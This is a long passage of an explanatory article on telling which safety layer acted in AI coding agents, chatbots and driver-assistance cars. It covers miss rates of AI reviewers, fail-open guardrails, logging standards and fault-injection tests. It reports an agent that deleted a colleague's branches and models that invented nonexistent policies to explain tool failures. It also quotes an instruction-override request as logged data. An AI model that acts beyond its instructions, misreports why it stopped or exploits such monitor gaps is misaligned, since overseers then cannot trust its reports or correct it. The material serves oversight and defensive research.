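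A programmer who received poor code from Fable 5 would then have been unable to tell whether the task was too hard, the model had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. The secrecy would also have made the safeguard's mistakes harder to correct, because Anthropic asks users to report requests that its classifiers wrongly flag, and users can't report a flag they don't know about.

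Researchers objected within hours of the release on 9 June. The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give programmers a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

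Some coverage of the reversal confused the two designs. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the original safeguard would have switched users to a less capable model, but the system card had ruled that out. A user might discover a switch by checking the model's name, as the Codex user did, but under the original design the name would have stayed the same.

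### One command, six possible stops

Several of the safety layers in a coding agent can stop the same action. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a shared code repository, and the agent is about to delete a branch (a separate line of work) that a colleague still needs. Anthropic has recorded a similar incident, in which its agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository.

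The model might recognise the problem and never propose the deletion. If it does, a permission rule might deny the command. A sandbox might also stop it. By default, Codex has no network access and usually can't change anything outside the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and a person or a second AI system decides.

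The last layer is a monitor that reviews activity later, so it can't save the branch, but it may still act against the account, sometimes with little explanation. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes finishing a task with Codex and getting an automated warning about a day later. The developer appealed, but the reply didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved.

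Human approval is becoming a less common safeguard layer. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, a classifier decides whether to allow an action instead of the user. OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. A user who saw only those 3 interruptions would not know about the other 4 denials.

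Interrupting people less often may itself make them safer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had written rules allowing every command that starts with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. If such a rule lets a harmful command through, the permission layer has worked as the user configured it.

### How often do the reviewers miss something?

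Published error rates for these AI reviewers vary widely. A summary by gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's figures, and Trębacz and colleagues report OpenAI's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of Claude Code that produced a third set.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
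| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections, three main types | 0.7% |
| Stress test: all dangerous actions | 81% |
| Stress test: dangerous actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each test used different actions and judgements of what was dangerous. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise, since about 9 misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. OpenAI's miss rate for prompt injections rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when the test includes all types, though Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional misses weren't serious.

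The stress test used 128 scenarios involving jobs such as deleting branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. An AI judge, with some human checking, decided that the system should have blocked 142 of the agent's 253 actions. The system let 115 of those 142 through.

The classifier was responsible for only some of the misses. BestHub reports that 160 actions reached it, and the published percentages imply that 91 of those were dangerous and that it missed 64. The other 51 missed actions never reached the classifier, so improving its judgement would not catch them, but sending it more actions might.

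Anthropic's results show a similar problem within a single layer. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. On 10,000 real actions, the false positive rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for both stages together. If nearly all the actions were harmless, the second stage prevented about 800 unnecessary blocks. But the miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions rose from 6.6% to 17%, so the second stage also seems to have allowed about five that the first had caught. A log that recorded only "classifier: approved" would not show that the first stage had flagged an action.

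### What the agent's log names as the source

Agent logs often record who or what made a permission decision, but the labels haven't been updated to cover newer safety layers. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Codex's log recorded whether a decision came from "config" or "user". Neither label clearly describes Auto-review, which OpenAI released that month.

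Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has six log labels for the source of a decision. According to Anthropic, the source can be the configuration, a "hook" (custom code that runs at set points), or one of four kinds of user choice. The user labels are helpful because they distinguish a permanent permission from a temporary one, and a rejection from an abort. But none of the six names a classifier, so if this part of the log includes a classifier's decision, that decision must appear under a label meant for something else.

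| What stopped the deletion | Label in Codex's log, April 2026 | Label in Claude Cowork's log |
|---|---|---|
| The model never proposed it | No decision to record | No decision to record |
| A permission rule | config | config |
| An AI reviewer | No label of its own | No label of its own |
| The user | user | user_reject or user_abort |

The label "config" can also hide a person's decision. If a programmer once allowed every Python command and the agent later runs a harmful one, that command is still labeled "config," even though the programmer wrote the rule that allowed it.

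A sandbox may leave different evidence. Codex separately records whether each action succeeded, so a command that the sandbox stopped could appear as an approved action that failed. Someone would have to read the details of the failure to distinguish it from an ordinary software error.

### Asking the model why it stopped

A model's explanation of a refusal is weak evidence of which layer acted. If a classifier blocked the request before the model produced any output, the model made no decision that it could explain. Asking the model is still the easiest way to investigate a refusal, and Anthropic allows questions such as "why did you do that?"

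After a switch, a user who asks why an answer stopped may be asking a different model from the one that wrote it. Claude's apps stay on the replacement model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it. If a classifier cuts off Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the API passes the partial text to the replacement but not Fable 5's reasoning. Opus 4.8 might then fluently explain why "I" stopped, although Fable 5 wrote the unfinished answer and a classifier interrupted it.

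Asking the model would have been even less useful with Fable 5's original hidden safeguard. If Anthropic had altered the model's internal computations, the conversation would have contained no record of the change. The model could have had no information about the safeguard and still denied holding anything back.

Even when the model itself refused, it wrote its explanation afterward. The explanation may mention a risk that often justifies refusing, whether or not that risk affected this answer. The reasoning produced before the refusal would be better evidence of why the model refused, but Anthropic blocks requests to reproduce it word for word. Programmers can get a summary of that reasoning, though it may leave out the step that led to the refusal.

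An agent's explanation of why it was stopped deserves more trust if the layer that stopped it supplied a reason. Auto-review gives a reason when it denies an action, and Codex can pass that reason on to the user. For Claude, a programmer can compare the model's explanation with the stop reason field. If the field reads "refusal", a classifier intervened, even if the model's later explanation presents the decision as its own. People using the chat apps don't see this field, so when there is no notice, they have little evidence besides the wording of the reply.

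## What would a log have to record?

A log can settle most arguments about which safeguard acted without recording everything the system did. In the cases described so far, people made mistakes because they lacked one or more of about ten facts. The table lists these facts, each with a confusion it would clear up.

| What to record | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|
| An event identifier that every layer uses | In Codex's log, a command that the sandbox stopped can look like an approved command that failed for some other reason |
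| Times from synchronised clocks | A driver who braked just before a Level 2 system disengaged can look like one who braked in response |
| Each layer's state: off, available, active, overridden or failed | In Tempe, AEB was off, but an investigator could have thought that it had missed the pedestrian |
| Whether anything asked the layer to act | Maiorano's session monitor blocked nothing because the test gave it no sessions |
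| What the layer received | WildGuard looked useless against requests in images, which it never received |
| Its verdict | A final approval can hide an earlier stage's warning |
| Its action | A layer can reach the right verdict without stopping anything |
| Who or what caused each change of state | A driver who cancels a system with a button can look like a system that gave up |
| Software and threshold versions | Claude Code kept its name when a classifier took over decisions that users had made |
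| The final outcome | "Minimal risk condition reached" could have made the San Francisco pullover look like a success |

The states need careful definitions. An available layer is switched on and ready but hasn't intervened, as is the case for AEB nearly all the time. An overridden layer is still on. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), a rule on automated lane keeping from UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, defines an override as a driver's input that takes priority "while the system is still active". Steering and speed need separate states, as the Katy crash showed.

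A log should distinguish between "nothing happened" and "nobody knows", rather than leave the field blank in both cases. The UN rule on event data recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the recorder to store the failure when a sensor has no reading because it has failed. Safeguards could follow the same principle, but a layer that has crashed can't log its own failure, so another component has to detect that it has stopped logging.

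A log would have to record both the verdict and the action, as an experiment in *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) shows. The paper's safety system for small language models checks each request before the model receives it. In one test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the researchers let the check reach and record its usual verdicts but stopped its rejections from taking effect. The share of harmful requests that the whole system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, but a log of verdicts alone would have looked the same in both conditions.

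Another of their tests also shows why a log needs the input field. When the system answers from retrieved documents, a final check compares the answer with those documents. The researchers withheld the documents from this check in 200 cases and changed nothing else. The check then blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%, and its share of correct decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Someone who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that a developer had made the check stricter. A record of the check's input would have shown that the documents were missing.

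### A log for one stop

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with its Level 2 system on, and a stopped van is 65 metres ahead. The system starts to brake, but the driver sees no reason for it and overrides the system by pressing the accelerator. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) then brakes the car. The log would record each of these actions, and every entry would also carry the same event number and the software version of the layer concerned.

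| Time | Layer | State | Received | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Level 2 speed control | Active | Camera and radar data | Brake for stopped van | Brakes at 2 m/s² |
| 0.0 s | AEB | Available | Radar data | No need to brake yet | None |
| 0.5 s | Driver | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Presses accelerator |
| 0.5 s | Level 2 speed control | Overridden; cause: accelerator | Camera and radar data | Brake for stopped van | None; car holds 19 m/s |
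| 0.5 s | Level 2 steering | Active | Camera data | Stay in lane | Steers |
| 2.0 s | AEB | Active; cause: predicted collision | Radar data | Brake hard | Brakes at 9 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | Level 2 speed control and steering | Off; cause: AEB | None | None | None |
| 2.2 s | Driver | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Releases accelerator |
| 4.1 s | Outcome | | | | Car stops almost 7 metres short |

The Level 2 system acted first, and the log also shows that AEB was working at that moment and had decided to wait.

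To find out which layer changed the outcome, an investigator can again remove one layer's braking from the log and leave the rest unchanged. The car hits the van at roughly 65 km/h without AEB, but still stops just under 3 metres short without the Level 2 system's half-second of braking. The same method works for the driver's mistake. If the driver had left the accelerator alone, the car would have stopped about 15 metres short, so the override reduced the margin by 8 metres.

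The primary layer detected the van, and its speed control requested braking throughout, but the driver prevented it from braking. A record with only "Level 2 system: on" and "AEB: activated" would have suggested that the primary layer had missed the stationary van and AEB had compensated. An engineer reading that record might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the camera software.

As in the earlier stop, what would have happened without AEB depends on what the driver would have done. If the driver had braked fully at 2.3 seconds, the car would have stopped about a metre short of the van, but if they had waited until 2.4 seconds, it would have hit the van. The driver released the accelerator at 2.2 seconds, perhaps because they had just noticed the van and were about to brake, or perhaps because AEB's sudden braking had startled them. More frequent measurements wouldn't distinguish these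 explanations, because the "unknown" entries concern what the driver saw and decided. A camera facing the driver would help establish what they saw, and an interview might help establish what they decided.

The log also can't show whether the Level 2 system would have braked hard enough if the driver had not overridden it. To answer that, engineers would have to rerun the software from the moment of the override.

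### A log for one request

The next log, also invented, is for a request that an input filter lets through and an output filter stops. A user sends a harmless-looking sentence with an attached image that contains the harmful part of the request. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Time | Layer | State | Received | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Input filter | Active | Text only | Allow: 0.31, limit 0.80 | Passes request on |
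| 0.04 s | Model | Active | Text and image | Answer | Writes a draft |
| 2.40 s | Output filter | Active | Draft only | Block: 0.93, limit 0.70 | Withholds draft and sends fixed refusal |
| 2.41 s | Account monitor | Available | Nothing | Not asked | None |
| 2.41 s | Outcome | | | | User gets fixed refusal |

The input filter returned a verdict first, but the output filter was the first layer to block anything. That block also changed the outcome, because the draft was ready to send.

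Whether the primary layer failed depends on which layer was meant to handle such requests first. The input filter let a harmful request through, but it received only the text, which was harmless. Lowering its threshold would probably block more harmless text and still miss the next image. The model received the whole request and answered anyway, so it is more likely to be the layer that failed. Without the "received" column, a reader would naturally conclude that the input filter had made a mistake.

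All of this assumes that the draft was harmful. If the output filter flagged it wrongly, neither of the earlier layers missed anything, and the only failure was an unnecessary refusal. A score of 0.93 isn't enough to tell whether the filter was right, so someone has to read the draft.

Part of the counterfactual is easier to establish here than in the car. If the output filter had been off, the user would have received the draft, which still exists. But the log doesn't show whether the input filter would have blocked the request if it had been able to process images, or whether the model would have refused on a second attempt. Finding out requires more runs or a shadow evaluation, in which a layer is also run on a case that another layer has already decided.

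### What the NTSB asked for after Williston

Cars have had crash recorders for decades, but these were not designed to show who or what was driving. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017), a report on the 2016 crash near Williston, explains that federal rules at the time did not require US manufacturers to install an event data recorder, but did specify what an installed recorder must record and how others could retrieve the data. By NHTSA's estimate, about 92% of light vehicles had a compliant recorder by the 2010 model year. The share then began to fall as manufacturers built automated systems that collected data in their own ways.

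The rule listed 15 kinds of data, chosen more than a decade earlier. The NTSB thought them inadequate for "even the simplest questions" about who or what had controlled an automated car. For example, if a recorder stores only that the brakes were on, the entry looks the same whether the driver, the Level 2 system or AEB applied them.

The Tesla in Williston had recorded much more than the rule required, but only Tesla could retrieve the data. Investigators learned from the data that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

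The NTSB made three recommendations about data.

| Recommendation | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| H-17-37 | The Department of Transportation should define the data needed to understand automated control in a crash, including which system had control and how often and how long it acted |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA should use that definition as a benchmark for new cars with automated control, and investigators and regulators should be able to get the data |
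| H-17-40 | NHTSA should set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems on |

Three days after the NTSB adopted its report, NHTSA asked SAE International to help develop industry standards for the data. In its formal reply, NHTSA (2018) said it would rely on voluntary guidance until the industry agreed on what to record. It confirmed that no manufacturer had to record the use of driving automation at any level from 1 to 5. It asked the NTSB to classify all three recommendations as open, with an acceptable response.

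There was a reasonable argument for waiting in 2018. These systems differed a great deal between manufacturers, and a rule written too early might have fixed the wrong list of data, as the 15 older items had shown. But that argument weakens each year. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) repeated the call for standard data. A later page, NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still lists the lack of any recording requirement for automation as a problem. It marks several other recommendations as closed, one in September 2024, but none of these three.

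NHTSA has since carried out part of H-17-40. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes in a standard form, but not to report miles driven. In December 2024, NHTSA also lengthened the pre-crash recording required of event data recorders in future models from 5 seconds to 20. That would help in a case like Spring, where the recorder covered only the final acceleration. But a longer record showing only that the brakes were on still wouldn't identify who or what applied them.

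### The UN's codes for who took control

UN Regulation 157 comes much closer to the minimum record. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on suitable motorways until they ask the driver to take over. Each car must have a data storage system whose stated purpose is to show how the automated system and the driver interacted. UNECE's later version, which covers lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, requires a record of each change of control and the reason for it.

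If the driver ends automated driving, the entry records one of four causes: the off switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. The accelerator and brake count only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If the driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, the system can demand that they take over, and that demand has its own codes. Other codes cover demands caused by a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event such as roadworks, a system failure, or a driver who is unresponsive, unbuckled or out of the seat.

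These codes would answer questions that California's old disengagement reports often left open and that its new failure reports don't cover. They would also record when the automated system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. If a driver says after a crash that they turned the wheel and the car didn't respond, such an entry would support their account.

The most important omission from the list is braking by a separate AEB function, although the recorder must log when the lane keeping system starts and ends its own emergency manoeuvres. If the car in the invented stop had this recorder and the driver had taken over completely, the last entry would be the takeover, and a reader could easily credit the driver with the hard braking that followed.

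The recorder also doesn't have to store what the system detected. An entry for an unplanned event doesn't include its cause, such as rain, roadworks or missing lane markings. If the system fails to detect a hazard, there may be no entry until the collision.

The list includes an entry for the start of a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop, but not for how the manoeuvre ended. A log of the San Francisco pullover might therefore not have recorded the dragging.

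Timing is the other weakness. The recorder's clock has to be accurate only to within one second, and entries are in whole seconds. The recorder must still show the order of its own entries when they have the same time, but that doesn't help an investigator compare them with another device's. Two clocks that are each accurate to within a second can differ by up to two seconds. In the invented stop, AEB braked 1.5 seconds after the driver's override, so separate logs with clocks like these could put the two events in the wrong order.

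The regulation connects the recorder to the car's event data recorder. After a crash, an investigator can retrieve the control entries from at least the last 30 seconds along with the ordinary crash data. If there were none, they can retrieve the most recent activation and deactivation since the car was switched on. If a crash happens 40 seconds after an unnoticed override, the investigator can therefore still find the last change of control, which a fixed 30-second window would miss.

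### The 2026 rules and other standards

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must fit a data storage system and monitor how their cars perform in service.

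The forum adopted two versions, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States helped write the global technical regulation, but it doesn't automatically become US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into its national rules, but can decline if it gives its reasons.

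The accompanying guidance goes further than Regulation 157. It recommends timestamped entries for activation, deactivation, fallback responses and any departure from the conditions the system was designed for, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. Around the time of a collision, the recorder would also keep continuous data on the car's movements and sensors, which should make it possible to compare what the system detected with what it did.

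In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed a correction that made images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the Tempe crash, the system first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so the images would have included the whole sequence from detection to impact. In the San Francisco crash, the robotaxi began to drag the woman less than 2 seconds after hitting her but stopped only after 8.8 seconds. If the first impact had triggered the recording, the images would have shown most of the dragging but not the end.

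China's mandatory standard for automated driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. China is also preparing mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that build on the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The engineering body IEEE has a standard for the same type of recorder, IEEE 1616.1, but it is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it.

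These recorder rules are mainly about cars that drive themselves, whereas many of the disputes in earlier sections concern Level 2 cars.

### Decision traces for AI systems

No rule like the one for crash recorders lists the events that AI developers must store for each safeguard. The closest is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It mostly describes the logs' purposes, including finding risky situations and monitoring the system after sale, and lets the developer choose which fields to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must include when the system was in use, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result.

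A developer could probably satisfy the general part of Article 12 with logs that don't distinguish a guardrail's block from a model's refusal. The logging duty also doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

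Software engineers already have a common format for following a request through many components. OpenTelemetry, the open standard behind Codex's log, gives each request an identifier and each step a start time, an end time and a link to the step that called it. These fields cover the first two items in the minimum record. Developers have to add a safeguard's verdict, threshold and state themselves, and they may label them differently.

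SAFESHIELD's "Decision Trace" is a more complete design. The system makes four decisions about a request: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, the trace records the request's identifier, the time, the stage responsible, the rule or threshold applied, the evidence used, and the outcome. It records decisions to let something pass as well as decisions to block.

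One of the two log records that Zhou and colleagues print is for a request that told the model to ignore its previous instructions and explain how to make a bomb. The record lists the rule that blocked it as "block_instruction_override", so the system caught the attempt to override its instructions. Anyone who saw only the refusal would assume that the bomb was the reason. The difference matters to a developer who is thinking of relaxing that rule. The record doesn't show whether another check would have stopped the request for a bomb on its own, because the first block ended the process.

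The other record is for a question about the capital of France, which passed every stage in 917 milliseconds. Its "rule" field is empty. A request can pass SAFESHIELD's first stage either because it matches a list of harmless patterns, in which case the other checks don't affect the decision, or because no check flagged it. The empty field doesn't show which of these happened, though the full log may.

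The next table compares the trace with UN Regulation 157.

| Fact | UN Regulation 157 | SAFESHIELD's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Common identifier | None, though investigators can retrieve entries with crash data | Request identifier |
| Times | Whole seconds, with order kept | Timestamp |
| Layer's state | Active, overridden, off or severely failed | Not listed |
| What the layer received | Not listed | Evidence it consulted |
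| Decisions not to act | Not listed | Recorded |
| Cause | Coded reasons | Rule, threshold or classifier verdict |
| Software version | Required | Not listed |
| Outcome | Detected collision | Answer released or blocked |

The UN's codes cover changes of control well but are weak on why a layer did nothing, while the trace is strong on reasons but doesn't record whether a layer was switched off or broken. The trace also has no field for the model's own decision. If the model writes a refusal and the refusal passes the final check, the log would presumably show a released answer. A developer who wanted to calculate guard share from these traces would have to add that field.

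SAFESHIELD handled 102 of 600 difficult test requests wrongly. Zhou and colleagues argue that a developer can use the traces to find the stage where each of these first went wrong. That is plausible given what the traces contain, but the researchers did not test whether human auditors could do it.

### Storage, cost and privacy

The minimum record takes very little storage. According to a note in Regulation 157, based on one country's study, 2,500 timed entries correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. At a generous 100 bytes each, those entries take up 250 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, so someone who uses the system heavily may have less than six months of history.

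Fourteen seconds of images from one camera, at ten images a second and 200 kilobytes each, take up 28 megabytes, more than a hundred times as much as six months of entries. That is still cheap to store for one crash, but would be expensive to keep, or send to the manufacturer, for every hard stop that a fleet makes.

For a car, protecting the data probably costs more than storing it. UNECE requires the entries to survive a severe impact and to remain retrievable if the car's main power supply fails. The recorder must resist tampering, and anyone with the manufacturer's instructions must be able to read it through a standard port, subject to national law. Meeting these requirements might not have saved the storage that burned in Spring, because the test is for impact.

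AI logs are also small if they leave out the text. Five entries of 200 bytes make a kilobyte per request, so a service with a million requests a day would log about a gigabyte a day. But reviewers often need the text, which is by far the most sensitive part. SAFESHIELD's sample records contain the user's whole prompt. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their marriages, and a log that includes prompts could expose those details.

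A developer could store a hash instead, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the user later produces the original message, the hash can confirm that the filter received it, but can't help anyone judge whether the filter was right to block it. A sensible compromise would be to keep verdicts, states and versions for every request, but to keep the text only for blocked requests and a random sample of the others, and only for a limited time. Without the random sample, reviewers would find the unnecessary blocks but not the harmful requests that every layer missed.

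The UN has a neater solution for cars. If national law requires it, the control entries retrieved with the crash data must leave out the date, the time and anything else that identifies the car or its owner. The recorder instead gives each time as the number of seconds before the crash trigger, which is enough to work out which layer acted first. But to match the entries with something outside the car, such as a phone record or traffic camera footage, investigators have to establish the time of the crash some other way.

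## How can an attribution be tested?

A log can have every required field and still list the wrong layer. For example, software might label every hard stop "AEB" because it classifies stops only by how sharply the car slowed. The most direct way to find such mistakes is fault injection, which means deliberately disabling, delaying or corrupting a layer in a test. Engineers then know which layer must have acted and can check whether the log recorded it correctly.

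Suppose engineers drive a car with three braking layers towards a soft dummy van 300 times. They let only one layer brake in each run and test each layer 100 times. These invented results form a confusion matrix, a table that compares the true answer with the recorded one.

| What really braked | Log lists Level 2 | Log lists driver | Log lists AEB | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 system | 96 | 1 | 3 | 4% |
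| Driver | 4 | 90 | 6 | 10% |
| AEB | 14 | 4 | 82 | 18% |

An entry's reliability also depends on how often each layer acts on the road. Suppose that out of 1,000 real stops, the Level 2 system makes 900, drivers make 80 and AEB makes 20. With these error rates, fewer than 5% of the log's entries are wrong. But the log lists AEB about 48 times, and only 16 of those entries are right, because the small share of Level 2 stops mislabeled as AEB outnumbers the real AEB stops. An analyst who has the matrix can work backwards from the logged totals to the true ones, but can't tell which 16 AEB entries are correct.

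A log is more likely to be wrong when two layers act almost together than when only one is working. Engineers should therefore also do runs that delay AEB until, say, a tenth of a second after the driver brakes. It is also worth disabling every layer in some runs to check that the log doesn't show any of them as having acted when the car hits the dummy.

### Injecting faults into driving systems

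Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested whether safeguards prevent crashes. They did not test whether a log identifies which safeguard acted, but their design would also suit that test. They ran OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system, in a simulator and falsified its estimate of the distance to the car ahead, the curve of the lane, or both. They then switched on different combinations of automatic emergency braking (AEB), a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, and a check that blocks extreme commands. They ran each combination 120 times for each type of fault. With no safeguards, every run ended in an accident.

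These are some of the results for false distances.

| Safeguards switched on | Accidents prevented | AEB braked | Driver braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB using the falsified data | 19% | 19% | – |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 100% | – |
| AEB with its own sensor, driver and command check | 100% | 83% | 93% |

With all three safeguards on, both AEB and the driver must have braked in at least 77% of the runs. The outcome doesn't show which of them was needed, but the runs with AEB alone show that AEB would have been enough.

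AEB alone also prevented 41% of the accidents from false lane curves, although it isn't designed for lane keeping. The car was speeding towards the vehicle in front, and AEB stopped it before it left the lane. A log that listed AEB would be right about which layer acted, but a reader could wrongly conclude that AEB had detected the steering problem.

When the researchers falsified both distance and curve, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver, command check and AEB together prevented only about 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to AEB overriding the driver. This is doubtful because, in their own table, the driver and command check prevented 38% without AEB. Adding AEB to those two therefore helped. The comparison with the driver alone changes two layers at once, so it is a poor basis for blaming either.

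Where engineers inject the fault also matters, because covering a camera, for example, may disable several layers that share it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) avoids this by recording the driving software's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present, as if the software had missed it. This tests every safety design against the same mistake.

Choosing faults from a hazard analysis is more efficient than choosing them at random. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), which tested an early version of OpenPilot, faults chosen this way covered more of the dangerous situations than random ones did. *FaultGene* (2026) estimates that automation cuts the time needed to prepare each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes.

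### Injecting faults into guardrails

Switching off an AI safeguard requires deciding what happens to the requests it would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show how much this decision matters in BARBICAN, their own gateway for screening the text that passes between AI models and software tools. One of its stages, a classifier for borderline cases, received 7,453 of 25,000 test prompts.

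| What happens to those prompts with the classifier off | Final decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Gateway treats them as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Gateway leaves them unresolved and blocks most of them | 135 |
| Gateway treats them as malicious, its normal response to a missing classifier | 12 |

A developer could therefore report any of these three numbers as the classifier's contribution. A better test leaves the classifier in place and replaces its verdicts. When the researchers changed every verdict to "malicious", 12 decisions changed, and when they changed every verdict to "benign", another 140 did. Those 152 prompts, all of them attacks, were the only ones the verdicts could have affected.

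So even a perfect classifier could not have done better than one that always answered "malicious". The researchers confirmed this by installing a much stronger classifier. It judged 202 harmless prompts benign, but the gateway's other rules still blocked all of them.

This kind of test can detect a layer that works but has no influence. In a simulated system built from public classifiers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş introduced a fault that stopped "benign" verdicts from releasing anything. Replacing the verdicts revealed the fault in all 42 settings they tested. Comparing the system's accuracy with the healthy version's revealed it in 20. Monitoring the classifier's own accuracy revealed it in none, because the classifier hadn't changed.

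In the opposite failure, a safeguard detects a threat but nothing blocks it. This happened in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building filters, where a detector reported a match but the system still released the text because no code connected the match to the block. Liao (2026) reproduced this in *Monitor-Validity Failures* with a "canary", a harmless marker that the safeguard is supposed to catch. The test puts the marker in one part of the input and checks separately whether the safeguard received it and whether the system acted on the result. Liao confirmed 18 failures of either kind across 11 projects by running the test before and after each repair. The cases were chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce, so they don't show how common the problem is.

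Some failures appear only when a layer breaks. According to *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), Google's programming agent Gemini CLI has an optional check that asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns an ordinary "allow". Two later guards are designed to block the action when a check fails, but they don't activate because the failure looks like approval. A log of verdicts would also show "allow". Engineers could test for this by cutting off the model's reply and checking whether the log records "failed" or "allow".

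Fault injection can also test how an agent explains its own failures. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, made software tools return empty or broken data to four older models, including GPT-4o, so the true cause was always a tool failure. In 396 usable responses, the models acknowledged a technical problem 171 times, treated the bad data as a real result 224 times, and once blamed a limit on what they could do. When the instructions emphasised privacy and security, 15 of 380 responses blamed a policy or restriction that didn't exist, which would have led an operator to credit a safeguard that never acted.

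Test data for attribution should include injected faults that caused no harm. *Aegis* (2025), which creates labelled errors in teams of AI agents, keeps only runs where the error made the whole system fail. This suits the study of failures, but it removes the runs in which a later layer caught the mistake. Marking the injected fault on the log record of the affected step also helps, because nobody then has to match two records. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does this.

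### Asking every layer about the same case

Fault injection covers only the hazards that engineers think to stage. Shadow evaluation can use real cases because the extra layers' verdicts don't affect what happens in those cases.

Suppose an input filter blocks 10,000 requests in a month. The developer sends a random 500 of them to the model and withholds the answers from users. If the model refuses 350, it would probably have refused about 7,000 of the 10,000, give or take 400. The filter therefore changed what the user received in about 3,000 cases. To find out whether it prevented harm in those cases, someone has to read a sample of the withheld answers.

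To learn how much the layers' misses overlap, the developer also needs a random sample of requests that no layer blocked.

A shadow verdict is reliable for one decision but not for everything that would have followed. A user whose request is refused may reword it, and an agent that can't run a command may try another. If the original layer had allowed the request, the rest of the conversation would have been different.

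In driving, this problem begins within a second. Engineers can run driving software in the background of a real car, with live sensor data but no control over the brakes or steering. This approach, which the doctoral thesis *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021) develops, can show whether the software detected a van before the driver reacted. But once the driver brakes, the software receives data from a car that is already slowing down.

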